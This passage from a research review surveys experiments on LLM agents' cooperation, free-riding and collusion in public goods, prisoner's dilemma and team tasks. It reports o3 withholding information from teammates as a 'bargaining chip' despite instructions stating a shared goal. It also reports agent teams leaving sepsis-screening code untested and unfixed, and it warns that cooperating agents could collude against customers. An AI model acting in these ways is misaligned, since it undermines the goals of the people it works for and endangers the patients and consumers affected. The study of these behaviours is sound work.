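**Reasoning finds the dominant move.** The longer a model thinks, the more likely it is to notice that free-riding pays best in a one-shot game, whatever the others do. This fits GPT-4o's fall from 96% to 33%, and Llama's free-riding when it had no history. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept contributing with extended thinking, since the game is simple enough that it could have worked out the dominant move. It also doesn't explain the o1 groups' low earnings over ten rounds, because good reasoning about a repeated game should take account of how the other agents will respond, and groups that cooperated earned five times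 as much.

**Reasoning training may favour textbook answers.** Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Such a model might treat a public goods game as an exam question whose standard answer is to contribute nothing. That would explain why o1 and R1 defected so much in one-shot games, and why o1-mini's justifications often appealed to the Nash equilibrium. But GPT-4o became less cooperative without any new training, and R1 was more cooperative than V3 in Affonso's repeated games. This explanation remains a plausible guess because none of these experiments tested the same model before and after such training.

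The prompts encourage self-interest. Liu and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own payoff, and the prompts in *Corrupted by reasoning* showed each agent its total and its rank. When that game was presented as a story about a community project, o1-mini free-rode less. Differences in prompts and game rules could also help explain why Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved so differently across experiments. A shared prompt can't by itself explain a gap between two models, but it could widen the gap if a reasoning model pursues the suggested goal more consistently.

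**The developer's training sets the disposition.** This explanation fits Anthropic's models best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when they reasoned, and the four larger Claude models in Affonso's study all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. It would also fit the finding from CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, that newer models defect with or without reasoning. But cooperation also varied widely among models from the same company. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, and even Anthropic's Haiku models were about 30 points below its larger ones. Each model's training probably matters more than which company built it.

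## What does the finding imply for groups of AI agents?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude in *Corrupted by reasoning* that cooperation doesn't come automatically as models become more capable, and that it "may require targeted alignment". They don't claim that the free-riding models were selfish, and in their ethics statement they warn readers not to treat the models' play as evidence of "autonomous intent or moral reasoning".

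Later work supports that caution. An agent may give something up because it values what others get, or because it expects something in return. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate these motives by having models choose between packages that gave different numbers of credits to themselves and to another model, and varying whether future partners would see the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up more when its choices were public, which suggests that it cooperated partly for its reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous either way. But both models behaved differently when the prompt described the situation as a repeated evaluation, and Perrault and Wilder doubt that results from one setting predict behaviour in another.

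The main objection to drawing lessons from the 2025 game is that the free-riding agents may have understood their task correctly. A game with tokens, payoffs and a rank looks like a contest, and the prompts gave the agents no other goal. An agent that free-rides in the game might still work well in a software team, where everyone shares the goal of getting the same program to run.

### Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

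In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the ambiguity by telling each agent to maximise its own points. They tested six models in four one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players can gain by undercutting the other's price. David Guzman Piedrahita and Zhijing Jin worked on both this study and the 2025 paper.

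The newer models nearly always defected, both those that reasoned first (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2) and those that didn't (Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off). Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it still free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would shrink the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models that the 2025 paper found.

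Defecting was correct given the instruction, so this part of the study supports the objection. The team then added cooperation mechanisms, which are rule changes that can make cooperating the better choice for a self-interested agent. In the table, 0% means the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Gain recovered by an equal mix of models | Gain recovered after selection |
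|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again with 80% probability after each round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Agents change partners each round and see a partner's recent record | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Mediation | An agent can let a mediator with a published plan choose for it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% | 100% |

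The prisoner's dilemma shows why these changes work. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. With repetition, a defector gains 1 point now but can lose 1 in every later round, and on average four more rounds follow. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone, so nobody can exploit an agent that delegates. Under a contract that makes a defector give its partner 2 points, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

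The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every situation. Contracts also avoid the second-order problem of the sanctioning institution (SI), because the payment is automatic and no agent has to spend its own tokens to punish others.

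Reputation did surprisingly badly. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these mechanisms can in principle support full cooperation among rational agents, but the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Showing them the records of the partner's earlier partners, which should help them tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one, lowered the gain from 32% to 23%. The order of the three best mechanisms is less certain, because each combination of models played only three times and the reported margin on repetition's 59% is ±14 points.

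The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to whichever models earn most. A model's share of the population grew if it earned more than average and shrank if it earned less. Without a mechanism, this drove out the more cooperative agents, because defectors exploited them. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that could establish and maintain cooperation earned the most. As they spread, they met one another more often, and nearly all the remaining losses disappeared.

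GPT-4o did poorly in these games too. It had never free-ridden in the 2025 experiment, but here it often failed to delegate to a mediator, and it sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A model that contributes readily among copies of itself isn't necessarily good at sustaining cooperation with others.

### What agents know about one another

The agents in "Corrupted by Reasoning" could not communicate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let agents exchange messages before acting in a four-player public goods game with punishment. Cooperation rose from 0% to 100% with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. This is limited evidence about reasoning models because o1-preview was the only one tested. The program also multiplied the pool by four, so each agent got back every token it contributed and had nothing to gain by free-riding.

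Talking helped less when contributing was costly. With the pool multiplied by 1.6, as in the 2025 game, talking raised the contributions of four non-reasoning models from 48% of their tokens to 71%, but lowered their average payoff over ten rounds from 184 tokens to 128. Those figures imply that punishment rose from about two tokens per agent per round to about four. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

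How often newer reasoning models cooperate depends heavily on their partner's behaviour. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner, which rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. They cooperated only 18% of the time with an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player interested while taking the larger share. Three older non-reasoning models had cooperated with generous partners about 74% of the time.

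In a game with no dilemma, where cooperating always pays best, the reasoning models cooperated every time, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time. This supports the objection, because it suggests that reasoning models defect in response to the incentives rather than from a general tendency to defect. But the two generations differ in much more than reasoning, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The newer models also differed from one another in the final round with a generous partner, where Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and displayed emotions.

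Agents may also cooperate because they expect a similar agent to make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players are inclined to defect, but one believes that if it switches to cooperating, the other will do the same with probability b. Switching then earns it 2b points on average instead of 1, so it should cooperate when b is above one half. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a score for their similarity to the other player. Six of the models always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated by the time it reached 80%.

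The 2025 prompts never mentioned that the other players were copies of the same model. This information might have changed the results, but it might not have helped much in a group of seven, since Kundu and colleagues found that similarity-based cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Similarity scores are also easy to misuse, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to them even when the prompt said they came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls.

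### When agents share a goal

If the objection is right, agents will cooperate once their instructions make the common goal clear. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this by telling groups of ten copies of a model to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent had tasks that needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. The agents only had to ask for what they lacked, answer requests and submit finished tasks.

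OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that did these three things, and o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. About 39% of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, including one that described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

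o3's withholding wasn't free-riding, because it saved nothing by withholding. It acted as if its teammates were trading partners, but that doesn't excuse it, since the instructions stated the shared goal. The evidence against o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, and its output fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests for it. The extra messages may have been more than it could handle.

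Reasoning doesn't explain the results either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, achieved 79% and never wrote about withholding, while GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, achieved 6%. General capability and performance were essentially uncorrelated across the eight models, all from 2025.

Small changes increased the models' output. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output, but this was still about half the simple program's. Spelling out the three steps raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

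Teams can also fail when every agent does its assigned job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single Claude agent with a project manager and eight coders running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not meet both the safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and the cost goal, so they had to choose a compromise.

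Teams running Claude Mythos Preview wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker on the news task. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined two measures. One coder was put in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's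 code, and the manager wrote a safety document for the team. Either measure alone had uneven effects.

This isn't free-riding either, because the agents had no separate payoffs to protect. It does resemble second-order free-riding, in that each agent leaves a common job to the others. But the researchers got an agent to take on the job just by making it clear whose job it was, without offering a reward.

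Agents' interests can conflict again when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users' requests compete for shared resources. Across these settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This is the closest of the three studies to a public goods game, because an agent can help its own user at the others' expense. However, the agents take from a shared resource rather than decide whether to contribute to one, and poor coordination could also explain some of the loss. An agent that puts its own user first may be interpreting its task correctly, even when this harms the group.

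### Training agents or changing the rules

Developers can train agents to cooperate, or the people who run a system can set rules that make cooperation in each agent's interest. The advantage of training is that agents still cooperate in situations for which nobody has written rules. The fine-tuning of Mistral-7B showed that training can work at least on a small scale. Claude Fable 5.1 was also generous when nobody would find out, which suggests that a model can be cooperative without an external incentive.

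But training protects a mixed group only if enough developers do it, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that users and providers may not. If defecting earns more, users have a reason to switch to agents that defect. Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from training. Madmoun and Lahlou gave agents written advice drawn from short games that rewarded defecting, and their average payoff in a longer public goods game was 27% lower than that of agents without advice. The advice was in the prompt rather than trained into the model, but a developer who trains a model on badly chosen games could run into the same problem.

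Rules work even if the agents are selfish, and in CoopEval they worked better as selection for high payoffs continued. But someone has to set them up and enforce them. In the experiments, a program carried out every contract perfectly, and the points accounted for everything that mattered. Companies whose agents trade with one another would need a trusted way to verify what each agent did and to transfer the payment. Rules also don't guarantee a good result, because everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four of CoopEval's mechanisms.

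The better choice depends on who controls the agents. A company running its own team can state the shared goal, assign responsibility and test how the chosen model behaves in that team, which is cheaper than designing a system of payments. The case for rules is stronger when the agents have different owners, because no owner can make the others use cooperative models. Training still matters then for whatever the rules don't cover.

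Both remedies can also help agents cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Two sellers who keep prices high are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma sense, because each could gain by undercutting the other, but their customers pay more as a result. Repeated contact, communication and enforceable contracts would all make such a cartel easier to maintain. Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues both warn about such collusion. A pricing agent that defects against its competitors may be doing what the public would want, so developers who train agents to cooperate also have to teach them when not to cooperate.
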